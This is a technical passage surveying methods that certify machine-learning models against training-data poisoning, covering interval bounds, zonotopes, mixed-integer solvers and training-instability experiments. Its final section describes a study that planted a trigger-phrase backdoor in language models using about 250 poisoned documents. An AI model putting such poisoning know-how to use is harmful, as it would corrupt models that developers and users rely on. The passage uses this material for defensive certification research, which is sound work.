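The tiny network used earlier to illustrate AGT shows the effect. In its second step, the hidden unit lies in $[0.472, 0.712]$ and the loss gradient in $[-0.361, 0.643]$. The lower bound on the gradient for $W_2$ is

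$$-0.361 \times 0.712 = -0.257$$

But the loss gradient is −0.361 only when the hidden unit is at its *lowest* value, 0.472. The lowest gradient that any weights in the box can produce is $-0.361 \times 0.472 = -0.170$.

The weights also appear twice, because the forward pass multiplies by $W^{(k)}$ and the backward pass multiplies by its transpose. At test time the weights are known, so using them twice would not cause this error.

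### Depth

These errors compound from layer to layer, which is the wrapping effect again, with layers instead of training steps. For example, a network without ReLUs could have layers of 100 units in which every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, with the signs arranged so that each layer preserves the length of any vector. Each layer makes the intervals $100 \times 0.1 = 10$ times as wide, so after three layers they are 1,000 times as wide. But if each input changes by at most $r$, the vector of all the changes is at most $10r$ long. The layers preserve that length, so no unit at any depth can change by more than $10r$.

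Sosnin and colleagues say that both interval and CROWN bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth. For the first layer's weights, the calculation goes forward through the whole network and then back through nearly all of it. In regression, a label enters only in the backward pass, so poisoned features affect the bounds more than poisoned labels of the same size, especially in deep networks.

### Networks trained to be easy to verify

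Interval bounds also do badly on ordinary networks at test time. According to Mirman and colleagues, verifiers can prove robustness for only a small percentage of the images that resist attack. Researchers get around this by changing the network through "certified training", which is different from the poisoning certificates described in the first section.

This works because the looseness depends on the weights. In the two-input network, $x_1$ reaches the output along two paths with opposite signs, and interval bounds don't account for the cancellation. A loss that penalises wide intervals discourages weights that rely on such cancellations. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) confirms that this kind of training tightens interval bounds but also strongly restricts the network. Surprisingly, training with intervals consistently gives better results than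 training with more precise bounds. Baader and colleagues attribute this to the more precise bounds being harder to optimise.

This lowers accuracy. In 2021 the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60%, according to Mirman and colleagues, while the best ordinary accuracy was above 95%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) still describes a trade-off between certified and ordinary accuracy. Its method combines interval bounds with training on attacked inputs, as other leading methods do.

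The remedy carries over only partly to poisoning. Lorenz and colleagues argue in the MIBP-Cert paper that errors in training-time certification accumulate over the steps and that training can't correct them. A test-time certificate concerns only the finished weights, so the developer can use the whole training run to make them easy to verify, but a poisoning certificate has to cover the training run itself. If the loss included a penalty on wide intervals, the certifier would also have to bound the gradient of that penalty while the weights are uncertain and the data may be poisoned.

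Training the network for robustness on trusted data beforehand can still help. Sosnin and colleagues did this in the retinal-scan experiment, then froze the convolutional layers. Frozen layers have fixed weights, so bounding their outputs is an ordinary test-time problem, where robust training fully applies. It keeps the intervals narrow when they reach the dense layers, but doesn't remove the uncertainty in those layers' weights, which are still being trained.

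Wider networks improve the best certified-training methods, but they loosened AGT's bounds in the household-power experiment. A likely reason is that extra units give certified training more ways to find weights with tight bounds, while AGT has to add up the uncertainty from more weights.

### Proved limits of interval analysis

Training can't remove the looseness completely even at test time. Mirman and colleagues prove this for a dataset of just three points on a line: −2 and 2 belong to one class, and 0 to the other. An ideal classifier would be robust around each point at every radius below 1, which is half the distance between neighbouring points. The function $1 - |x|$ does this if its sign determines the class, and a network can compute it as

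$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$$

For inputs in $[-r, r]$, the true outputs lie in $[1-r, 1]$, which is positive for every $r$ below 1. Interval arithmetic gives $[1-2r, 1]$, because it allows $x$ to be positive in one term and negative in the other. It therefore can't prove that the output is positive when $r$ is 0.5 or more.

Interval analysis might be more precise on another network, but the theorem shows that it cannot certify every interval on which the class stays the same, whichever ReLU network is used. An ideal classifier must output 0 at both −1 and 1, where the class changes. Mirman and colleagues prove that for any such ReLU network, the output range computed by interval analysis includes 0 for some smaller interval strictly between those two points.

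This result rules out exact interval bounds but still allows close approximations. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some network approximates it with interval bounds as close to exact as desired. Networks with one hidden layer are more limited. If points sit two units apart along the line and their classes alternate, no such network has an interval proof of robustness at radius 0.5 for nine or more points.

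Baader and colleagues show that even the tightest method that treats each ReLU separately can't give exact bounds for any network that computes the larger of two numbers. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) considers methods that treat all the ReLUs in a layer together. The reachable activations can form a shape with gaps or dents, which a convex description has to fill in. If a later layer has its lowest value in the filled-in part, the bound is inexact, and for some networks the error is arbitrarily large. The verifier can get exact bounds by splitting the input region into pieces or rewriting the network with extra ReLUs.

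All of these theorems concern inference, with fixed weights and a varying input. They don't show how loose a poisoning certificate must be.

### What the hardness results cover

An exact calculation would avoid the precision lost to these approximations, but complexity theory suggests it would probably take a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no known algorithm solves them in polynomial time in every case.

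*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) extends this to the special case of attacks on test inputs. Deciding whether some input within a given distance changes the prediction is NP-complete, so the complementary problem of proving that no such input exists is coNP-complete.

The MIBP-Cert paper makes the stronger claim that computing tight bounds on the final trained model is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, and cites Marro and Lombardi. Problems in $\Sigma_2^P$ are about whether some choice exists that works against every response, and researchers believe that the hardest of them are harder than anything in NP. But Marro and Lombardi's theorem is about whether a given network architecture has any weights that make its prediction on a given input robust to every small change in that input. The theorem doesn't involve training data, a training algorithm or poisoning.

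The claim is also unlikely to hold in MIBP-Cert's setting. With a fixed seed, anyone can check whether a poisoned dataset is a successful attack by training on it and looking at the prediction. If training takes a polynomial number of steps and uses fixed-precision numbers, this check takes polynomial time, so deciding whether an attack exists is in NP. The problem could then be $\Sigma_2^P$-hard only if NP and $\Sigma_2^P$ were equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

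Exact poisoning certification is still hard. When the attacker may also change the test input, as in FullCert, the problem is at least as hard as ordinary test-time verification, which is the special case of zero training steps.

Some networks can be analysed exactly even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi compared seven attacks with exact solutions for small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The best result from the seven overestimated the distance to the nearest successful attack by only 2% to 5% on average. But each exact solution covered a single forward pass. An exact analysis of FullCert's default run on Two-Moons would have to cover up to 1,000 updates with 100 examples each, or up to 100,000 forward and backward passes, all linked through the changing weights.

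## Can more precise sets or exact solvers keep the bounds narrow?

Sets more precise than boxes keep the bounds narrow for linear models, but they are much harder to use for neural networks, which multiply uncertain quantities at every layer. General-purpose optimisation solvers give the tightest bounds for neural networks, but they have so far handled only very small models and short training runs.

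### Zonotopes

A box stores the range of each weight and nothing about how the weights depend on the data or on each other. A zonotope stores some of these dependencies. It writes every uncertain quantity as a fixed centre plus multiples of shared *error symbols*, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1:

$$\theta = c + g_1 e_1 + g_2 e_2 + \dots + g_m e_m$$

For a model with several weights, $c$ and the $g_i$ are vectors. Quantities that contain the same symbol vary together. If $x$ lies in $[0,1]$, we write $x = 0.5 + 0.5e$, so $-x + x$ is exactly 0, whereas interval arithmetic gives $[-1,1]$.

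In the one-weight example from two sections ago, the label is $y = 0.1e$. If the weight has reached $\theta = re$, the next step of gradient descent gives

$$\theta' = re - 0.1\,(re - 0.1e) = (0.9r + 0.01)\,e$$

This is the true radius, which settles at 0.1. The terms combine automatically because they contain the same symbol.

Zonotopes also keep the bounds narrow in the eleven-weight example. We give each weight's initial uncertainty its own symbol, and every training step multiplies the vectors $g_i$ by the same matrix. Multiplying by a known matrix loses no precision, as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states for network layers with fixed weights. After 100 steps, the bound on the first weight is 0.011, which is the true value, whereas the best box has a radius of $4 \times 10^{14}$.

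### Linear regression on uncertain data

*Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses zonotopes to train linear regression models on data in which some features and labels may take any value in a known range. Its system, ZORRO, gives each uncertain value its own symbol. For example, a missing feature that must lie between 0 and 10 becomes $5 + 5e$, where $e$ is between −1 and 1.

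The model is ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the squared error to keep the weights small. With $n$ examples, features $X$ and labels $y$, the gradient is

$$\frac{2}{n}\left(X^\top X w - X^\top y\right) + 2\lambda w$$

If only the labels are uncertain, this expression is linear in the symbols. Uncertain features are harder because $X$ appears twice in the first term and $w$ already contains the symbols of $X$ from earlier steps, so the expression includes products of symbols. Keeping these products keeps the description exact, but its size grows exponentially with the number of steps.

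Zhu and colleagues therefore simplify the description at every step. *Linearisation* replaces each product of symbols with a new symbol, which discards the product's connection to the original symbols. *Order reduction* merges many symbols into a few by drawing a box around their combined effect, in coordinates chosen to fit the shape. Both are sound, but both add over-approximation. In one real example, the zonotope kept growing even though some finite zonotope contained all the optimal weights.

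ZORRO avoids this growth by looking directly for a *fixed point*, a zonotope that one more step of gradient descent would leave unchanged, instead of running the steps. Such a zonotope must contain the optimal weights for every possible dataset. For any given dataset, gradient descent that starts from a matching point inside the zonotope never leaves it, and because the loss is convex, the steps lead to the optimum wherever they start.

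A small example of our own shows how to find the fixed point. There is one training example with $y = 1$ and $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1, and no penalty. The best weight is $1/x$, so the true range is $[0.909, 1.111]$. ZORRO splits the weight into three parts:

1. *The centre* is the ordinary solution for $x = 1$, which is 1.
2. *The part that follows the data* contains the symbols of the dataset. With $x = 1 + 0.1e$, solving the linear terms of the gradient gives $-0.1e$.
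3. *The remainder* covers everything non-linear with a new symbol $f$ and an unknown radius $r$.

With $w = 1 - 0.1e + rf$, the terms left in $x^2w - xy$ (half the gradient) are

$$rf - 0.01e^2 - 0.001e^3 + 0.2\,r\,ef + 0.01\,r\,e^2f$$

The first term shrinks the remainder at each step, and the others can widen it by at most $0.011 + 0.21r$ in the same units. The two effects balance when $r = 0.011 + 0.21r$, so $r \approx 0.014$ and the weight lies in $[0.886, 1.114]$. This is only slightly wider than the true range, whereas plain intervals would have kept growing forever.

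A balance doesn't always exist. If $x$ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, the widening would include $1.25r$, which exceeds $r$. A penalty $\lambda$ above 0.25 would restore the balance by shrinking the remainder faster. In the general theorem, a solution also exists if $\lambda$ is at least some constant that depends on the data. Zhu and colleagues report that this constant is usually zero in practice. When it isn't, they split the zonotope into smaller pieces and solve each piece separately.

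They tested ZORRO on fuel consumption for 392 cars and on medical charges for 1,338 insurance customers. They counted a prediction as robust if its possible range was narrower than 5% of the range of all labels for the cars, or 0.8% for the charges. When labels were uncertain, ZORRO certified every prediction as robust at uncertainty levels where Meyer and colleagues' 2023 interval method failed on most of them. ZORRO certified fewer predictions when features were uncertain, because uncertain features produce more products to linearise. ZORRO's bounds on the test loss were close to the true range, which the researchers found by enumerating all the possible datasets, when the uncertainty was small, but they loosened as it grew.

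These experiments fix in advance which examples are uncertain. If an attacker could choose any $n$ examples, every example would need its own symbols, and a plain zonotope can't represent the constraint that at most $n$ examples have active symbols.

### What breaks in a network

A zonotope passes through a layer exactly only if the layer's weights are fixed. During training, the weights contain symbols too, so every layer creates products of symbols in the forward pass and more in the backward pass. ZORRO has to linearise one expression, whereas a method for networks has to linearise at every layer, in both passes, for every example.

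The ReLU causes further losses. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), a zonotope passes through a ReLU exactly only if the unit is stable, meaning that its input is always positive or always negative. Otherwise the output bends at zero, and no zonotope has that shape. For an input $e$ in $[-1,1]$, the usual replacement is $0.5e + 0.25 + 0.25f$, where $f$ is a new symbol. This keeps some of the dependence on $e$, but its range of $[-0.5, 1]$ includes negative values that a ReLU never outputs. The derivative is even harder to approximate with a formula linear in $e$.

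The fixed-point method also isn't justified for neural networks, because it relies on each dataset having one optimum that gradient descent reaches from any starting point. A network's loss generally has many minima, and where training stops depends on the starting weights, the order of the data and the number of steps. Even order reduction becomes computationally demanding, since it uses a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, as slanted boxes do. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of model would need their own zonotope techniques.

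### One exact training step at a time

In MIBP-Cert, Lorenz and colleagues give the equations of a training step to a solver instead of choosing a better shape. They write the equations as a *mixed-integer bilinear program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and the constraints may multiply two variables together.

Every quantity in the training step becomes a variable: the possibly altered features, the old weights, each unit's value, each derivative and the new weights. The equations of the forward pass, the loss, the backward pass and the update become constraints. A ReLU needs a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1. If $\hat z$ is the unit's input, with $L \le \hat z \le U$, and $z$ is its output, the constraints are

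$$z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \hat z - L(1-a), \qquad 0 \le z \le U a$$

When $a = 1$, the constraints force $z = \hat z$, and when $a = 0$, they force $z = 0$. The derivative of the ReLU is also $a$, so the backward pass can reuse this variable. MIBP-Cert trains with the hinge loss because it is piecewise linear and can be encoded in the same way.

The solver then finds the lowest and highest possible value of each new weight, which takes two optimisation problems per parameter. These ranges form a box, and the next step starts from it. Within a step, the solver keeps all the dependencies described in the previous section. For the network with two inputs, it finds the true output range of $[-4,0]$ instead of $[-4,2]$.

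These solvers use *branch and bound*. They first solve an easier version of the problem, for instance by letting $a$ be any number from 0 to 1. This gives a limit on how good any solution can be. They then split the problem into cases, such as $a=0$ and $a=1$, and discard every case whose limit is worse than a solution they already have. In the worst case, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables.

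### What MIBP-Cert certified

On Two-Moons, exact steps made a difference only at the largest radius. These are the certified accuracies when the attacker can change every feature by up to $\epsilon$:

| Radius $\epsilon$ | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGT | 83.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% |
| FullCert | 83.9% | 82.2% | 71.5% |
| MIBP-Cert | 83.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |

The comparison is imperfect because Lorenz and colleagues trained MIBP-Cert on 100 points but copied FullCert's figures from its original paper, which used 1,000.

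They also report standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.06 for MIBP-Cert and 3.6 to 11.2 for FullCert, and conclude that MIBP-Cert trains much more stably. But the units almost certainly differ. With 200 test points, accuracy changes in steps of half a percentage point, so runs that average 83.3% can't have a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. If MIBP-Cert's figures are fractions, they equal 5 to 6 percentage points, which is about half of FullCert's standard deviation at the largest radius but slightly more than FullCert's at the two smaller ones.

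The other comparisons use small public datasets:

| Dataset | Radius | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two classes | 0.1 | 88% | 100% |
| Iris, two classes | 0.2 | 76% | 92% |
| Iris, two classes | 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| Iris, three classes | 0.01 | 68% | 72% |
| Iris, three classes | 0.02 | 64% | 68% |
| Breast cancer | 0.001 | 83% | 94% |
| Breast cancer | 0.01 | 38% | 51% |

Each Iris test set has only 25 flowers, and the advantage with three classes amounts to one of them. The breast-cancer results are more convincing because they cover 100 test cases with 30 features.

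The solver accepts almost any constraint on the data, which allows threat models that intervals can't express. Lorenz and colleagues used this on a survey of 714 adults over 50, predicting how often each person visits a doctor from 14 multiple-choice answers about health, sleep and employment. They considered three possible problems with the training data:

| What may be wrong | Predictions that can't change | Certified accuracy |
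|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 56.3% |
| Missing answers on mental health could be any answer | 98.6% | 56.3% |
| Missing answers to any question could be any answer | 95.8% | 53.5% |
| People may have rated their mental health one level too high | 91.5% | 50.7% |

The paper defines certified accuracy as a share of the certified predictions, but its figures only fit as shares of all 71 people in the test set. On that reading, the model was right for 40 people, and 36 of those predictions remain certified under the over-reporting scenario. The model wasn't very accurate, but the data errors are realistic, and the result identifies which predictions they could affect.

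### The cost of an exact step

The Two-Moons network has two layers, 20 units per layer and 102 parameters, so each training step requires solving 204 optimisation problems, two per parameter. An epoch took 19 seconds on average at the smallest radius, compared with 0.01 seconds for FullCert. In a separate test of a single epoch at radius 0.01, the time rose from 0.75 seconds for 27 parameters to 27.7 seconds for 152. The time grew about 37-fold while the number of parameters grew less than sixfold, although Lorenz and colleagues say that training time corresponds roughly to the number of parameters.

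The amount of uncertainty matters even more. This is how many branches the solver explored in the first two training steps:

| Batch size | $\epsilon = 0.01$ | $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 36 |
| 100 | 116 | 174,552 |

With a larger radius, more units may be either on or off, so the solver has more cases to separate. The first steps are also the easiest, because the weights are known exactly at the start. According to the paper, the theoretical maximum is far higher than any of these counts, but a tenfold larger radius still increases the count 1,500-fold, so the solver is unlikely to handle much bigger problems.

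### Do exact steps stop the growth?

Lorenz and colleagues argue that MIBP-Cert avoids FullCert's divergence because its solver matches each weight with its own gradient, so the bounds can shrink. Under a convex loss, they argue, gradient descent moves every possible weight closer to its optimum, so each one meets the condition for convergence.

Both statements are true, but the box can still grow. In the eleven-weight example, even the best box keeps growing, although the loss is convex and every step is exact. The corner with the first weight at 1 and the others at −1 starts 3.3 from the optimum, and one step brings it to within 2.1. This is consistent with the convergence argument, but the step also raises the first weight to 1.4, so the box has to widen. The new box has corners 4.6 from the optimum, farther than any point that training could reach.

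The convergence argument therefore covers only the points that training can reach, not those the box adds. Exact steps stop the growth when there is only one weight, or when the weights hardly affect each other's gradients.

Lorenz and colleagues report no divergence in practice, but they usually trained for 5 to 10 epochs on Two-Moons. With 100 training points and a batch size of 100, each epoch is a single step, so these runs are too short to show whether the bounds would stay stable over hundreds of steps.

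### Several steps in one program

The alternative is to compute a box less often. In their 2025 paper on AGT, Sosnin and colleagues write the whole training run as one optimization problem, with a copy of the weights for each step, and compute a box only at the end. They can also bound chosen combinations of the final weights, which gives a polytope instead of a box.

This removes two other sources of looseness in interval AGT. Each example has one yes-or-no variable that records whether the attacker changed it, and these variables can sum to at most $n$. The limit therefore applies once to the whole dataset instead of separately to each batch. The attacker must also choose the same examples for all the weights.

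Because the full program is expensive, Sosnin and colleagues also consider approximations of it. One lets the yes-or-no variables take any value from 0 to 1. An attacker with a budget of one example could then half-poison two. Another replaces each product $c = ab$ with four linear inequalities, called McCormick envelopes. If $a$ lies in $[a_L, a_U]$ and $b$ in $[b_L, b_U]$, they are

$$c \ge a_L b + a\,b_L - a_L b_L, \qquad c \ge a_U b + a\,b_U - a_U b_U$$

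$$c \le a_L b + a\,b_U - a_L b_U, \qquad c \le a_U b + a\,b_L - a_U b_L$$

Suppose both numbers lie in $[0,2]$. If $a$ is 0, the inequalities correctly force $c$ to be 0, but if both numbers are 1, the inequalities only restrict $c$ to $[0,2]$. The envelope is exact at the edges of the range and loosest in the middle, so it works well only if the ranges are already narrow.

Using both approximations gives a linear program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time. The table shows how the size of each version grows for a network with $L$ layers of $W$ units, trained for $T$ steps with batches of $B$ on $N$ examples with $M$ features:

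| Version | Yes-or-no variables | Continuous variables | Constraints with products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | $WLBT + N$ | $W^2LT + WLBT + NM$ | $W^2LT + WLBT$ |
| Products relaxed | $WLBT + N$ | $W^2LBT + NM$ | 0 |
| Choices relaxed | 0 | $W^2LT + WLBT + NM$ | $W^2LT + WLBT$ |
| Both relaxed | 0 | $W^2LBT + NM$ | 0 |

Removing the products makes the program larger, because each product of a weight and an activation needs its own variable for every example. For two layers of 20 units, batches of 100 examples and 1,000 training steps, the exact version has about 4 million yes-or-no variables, and the linear version has about 80 million continuous ones.

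A *rolling window* keeps the programs smaller. Each program covers a few consecutive steps and ends with a box, from which the next program starts. With a window of one step, this is essentially MIBP-Cert.

### How much the longer programs gain

Sosnin and colleagues compared all these versions on 128 points in two half-moons. The model had 10 parameters, training took 14 steps, and the attacker could flip one label. The table gives the width of the final box, summed over the parameters. With plain intervals, this width was 339.7.

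| Steps per program | Both relaxed | Choices relaxed | Products relaxed | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311.3 | 296.4 | 207.5 | 198.5 |
| 3 | 275.4 | 244.8 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| 5 | 243.7 | 233.5 | 55.8 | 52.2 |
| 7 | 228.5 | 220.7 | 65.5 | 65.1 |
| 14 (all) | 207.7 | 201.9 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

Computing each step exactly but returning to a box after it reduced the width by only 42%, while covering the whole run in one program reduced it by a factor of 22. Most of the looseness in this experiment therefore comes from returning to a box, as the eleven-weight example suggests. A box also doesn't record which label the attacker flipped, so each new window has to allow for every possible flip again.

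The yes-or-no variables affect the bounds far more than the products do here. Even when it covered the whole run, the linear program gave looser bounds than solving each step exactly, one at a time.

Plain intervals took 2.2 seconds, the linear program for the full run took 157 seconds, and the exact program for the full run took 3,240 seconds. Surprisingly, exact windows of five steps took longer, about 15 hours in total. This is probably because the full program starts from known weights, so the solver only has to work out which of 128 labels was flipped, while every window after the first starts from a box of uncertain weights. Some of the windowed problems also seem to have reached the limit of one hour each, because the exact version with three-step windows gave looser bounds than its own relaxation, which couldn't happen if every problem had been fully solved.

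Retraining on all 128 possible flips confirmed the exact bounds. Some flip reached each end of each parameter's interval, so no smaller box could contain all the retrained parameters. The box still certified slightly fewer predictions than were actually safe, because it includes combinations of weights that no flip produces.

### Attack, training and test in one program

In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues removed this last box. Their exact formulation adds the test set to the program, which computes the final model's prediction for each test input and maximises the number of errors. The result is sound and complete for the given random seed because the program does not approximate the data changes, the training or the test.

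The program also bounds the errors on the whole test set jointly, so unlike in interval AGT, a single poisoned dataset has to cause all of them.

While the solver runs, it maintains two numbers. The first is the error count of the best *feasible solution* found so far. A feasible solution assigns every variable a value so that all the constraints hold. It is a working attack, because it contains a dataset that the threat model allows, together with the training run and errors that follow from it. The second number is the *dual bound*, the upper limit on errors that branch and bound has established for all the cases it hasn't ruled out. No allowed dataset can cause more errors than the dual bound, so it is a certificate.

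Suppose the solver has found an attack that causes 6 errors on 40 test points, and the dual bound is 11. The worst attack then causes between 6 and 11 errors, so at least 29 predictions are guaranteed to be correct. When the two numbers are equal, the solver has found the worst attack and proved it is the worst. If the solver stops before then, both numbers are still valid bounds.

To find better attacks, the researchers use a local search that swaps a few poisoned examples for clean ones and retrains many models at once on a graphics processor. To lower the dual bound, they first narrow the ranges $[L, U]$ in the constraints. Narrowing the range of the prediction on each test input separately would require solving two hard problems per input, so they instead solve two problems for a single imaginary input that may lie anywhere in a region containing all the test inputs. They then use the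 resulting range for every test input.

To model the substitution of training examples, the encoding keeps the original examples, whose ranges are narrow, separate from $n$ free examples that can be anything in the allowed domain. Binary variables then determine which examples' gradients enter each update. Without this separation, every example would need ranges wide enough to cover an arbitrary replacement.

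### How far the exact method reaches

Every model in the experiments is a single linear layer, although the formulation covers networks with ReLUs. The solver had one hour and eight processor threads per problem.

| Dataset | Training points | Test points | Features | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two classes | 80 | 20 | 4 | 8 arbitrary substitutions |
| Halfmoons | 100 | 40 | 9 | label flips |
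| Diabetes | 320 | 89 | 10 | 50 labels changed by up to 0.5 |

On Iris, the narrower ranges lowered the dual bound faster but barely helped find attacks. Adding the local search quickly produced strong attacks and greatly shortened the time needed for a proof. On Diabetes, the goal was to keep the training loss as high as possible throughout, and the optimal attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling.

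On Halfmoons, the solver proved its attacks optimal only for five or fewer flipped labels. There are about 79 million ways to flip up to five of 100 labels, and about 1.3 billion to flip up to six. Sosnin and colleagues note that for budgets of about four flips or fewer, the local search can try every combination. For label flips, the proofs therefore go only slightly beyond brute force. The Iris and Diabetes attacks demonstrate the method better, because the attacker there chooses real numbers, so the possibilities can't be enumerated.

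In all these settings, the earlier incomplete methods certified 0% of the test set. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets. On Iris, each batch had 20 examples, and methods that apply the attacker's budget to each batch have to assume that 8 of the 20 examples in every batch are poisoned.

For 6 or more flips on Halfmoons, the solver ran out of time but still returned a valid certificate. Sosnin and colleagues argue that such a certificate is never looser than one from the incomplete methods, because the solver starts from the ranges those methods compute.

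## How much would an exact certificate be able to prove?

An exact certificate would have no loose bounds, but it still couldn't certify a prediction that changes under some allowed dataset. Suppose a certifier proves 40 of 100 predictions robust, and known attacks change 25 of the others. An exact certificate would then certify between 40 and 75 predictions.

Sosnin and colleagues solved some small problems exactly, each as one program. The earlier methods certified nothing on these problems, clearly because their bounds were too loose. But the models were single linear layers. For larger networks there are no exact answers to compare with, so the best evidence comes from experiments that make one small change to a training run and measure how much the result changes.

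### One changed bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained image classifiers twice with everything identical except one initial weight, which they changed by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of one such pair differed by 10 percentage points after three passes through the data. By the end both were about 90% accurate. Across 100 such runs, though, two models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images on average, almost as many as if every random choice in training had been different:

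| Task and network | Disagreement after a one-bit change | Disagreement with all random choices varied |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 19.8% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 14 layers | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, 18 layers | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.30% | 0.56% |

An attacker who can nudge one training example can change the weights by at least this much. For the 14-layer network, an exact certificate could therefore cover at most about 89% of the predictions, even against a tiny attack. The real share is probably much lower, because the attacker can choose among many nudges and needs only one that changes the prediction for a given image.

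On MNIST the same effect is very small, so it probably explains little of FullCert's 60% certified accuracy on ones and sevens. Linear models didn't show the effect. Their training runs stayed close together, and no test predictions changed. Adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back, so the exact results on linear models are a poor guide to what an exact certificate could prove for a network.

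### When training is most sensitive

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, asked when during training a small change matters most. They copied a partly trained network, altered the copy's weights slightly, and finished training both on the same data in the same order. They then compared the two networks by measuring the *loss barrier* between them. To do this, they moved in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and recorded how far the loss rose above a linear interpolation between the two networks' losses.

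Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a barrier for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. The same changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of the training, and halfway through, only very large ones left any barrier. Summers and Dinneen had found the start of training no more sensitive than the next 50 of 500 epochs, but they switched on a source of randomness and left it on. Kwok and colleagues instead made one change and then removed all randomness. Poisoned data falls between these two cases, since the same examples come back in every epoch.

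Larger batches, a slower initial increase of the learning rate, and wider, shallower networks all made training more stable, though none of them removed the sensitivity at the start. However, wider networks had looser AGT bounds in the household-power experiment, so a design change can make training more stable while reducing what intervals can prove about it. More stable training may also be slower. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), nearby training runs separated strongly at the learning rates that trained a network almost fastest.

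Pretrained networks were far more stable than randomly initialised ones, which is encouraging for certificates that cover only fine-tuning. The pattern was less regular for language models, and on some tasks the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining was the most sensitive during fine-tuning.

This sensitivity grows far more slowly than the interval bounds. Kwok and colleagues looked for the exponential growth in distance between runs that simple theory predicts, and didn't find it. In the eleven-weight example, even the best possible box grows by 40% at every step. So the weights that training can reach may be spread widely, but they take up much less space than the boxes that long interval training produces.

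### Distance between weights and disagreement between predictions

Two networks can have very different weights and give identical predictions. The simplest way to produce such a pair is to swap two hidden units along with all their connections. Take a network that computes

$$f(x) = 3\max(0, x) + 1\max(0, -x)$$

Suppose a network has two hidden ReLU units, with incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 3 and 1. Swapping the units changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1 and the outgoing weights to 1 and 3, but the output for $x = 1$ is still 3. A box that contains both versions must also contain every network with incoming weights in $[-1,1]$ and outgoing weights in $[1,3]$, and the outputs of those networks for $x = 1$ range over $[0,6]$. If the predicted class changes at an output of 2, the box can't certify the prediction, even though both versions make the same one.

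More precise shapes, such as zonotopes and polytopes, don't help here because they are convex, as boxes are. Any convex set that contains both versions of the network also contains the one halfway between them, which ignores its input because both incoming weights are 0. Similarly, if training can reach two models with a high loss barrier between them, any convex set that contains both also includes bad models that training may never reach. A certifier that encodes the training and the test in one program avoids this problem because it never encloses the final weights in a convex set.

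Swapped units don't seem to explain the barriers that Kwok and colleagues measured. They searched for a reordering that would align the two networks, but the best one they found didn't lower the barrier. They take this as a sign that the networks compute different functions, although a better search might find a reordering that lowers it.

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) changed the data instead of the weights, which is closer to poisoning. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters and replaced one row of text in one batch of 256 rows, at step 200 of 9,536. They repeated this with three texts and eight seeds, comparing each run with an otherwise identical one. The final weights moved by 44% of the typical distance between runs with different seeds, but the loss barrier between the changed and unchanged runs was only 3% of the barrier between seeds. Fifty steps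 after the change, models that had seen one of the two readable passages predicted it slightly better. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this advantage.

This fits the other experiments fairly well, since step 200 is already 2% of the way through training. It is also somewhat reassuring for certification, but the inserted texts weren't designed to do harm, and a certificate has to cover the worst text. A certificate also has to cover individual predictions, which can differ even when the barrier in average loss is low. Summers and Dinneen's networks had almost equal accuracy but disagreed on one image in ten.

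### Successful attacks as a ceiling

The largest experiment on how few poisoned examples an attacker needs is the October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They planted a backdoor that makes a language model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice the amount of clean text. With three seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models.

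The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, the measure of how garbled the text became rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means the text is noticeably damaged. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the model with 13 billion parameters.

For these models, then, no sound certificate can guarantee normal output after the trigger if the attacker can add 250 documents. A guarantee against poisoning of 0.1% of the tokens would have to cover about 600 times as much poison as was enough to break the largest model. The attack failed with 100 documents, but another attack might succeed, so a certificate for 100 may still be impossible. The result doesn't limit certificates for prompts without the trigger.

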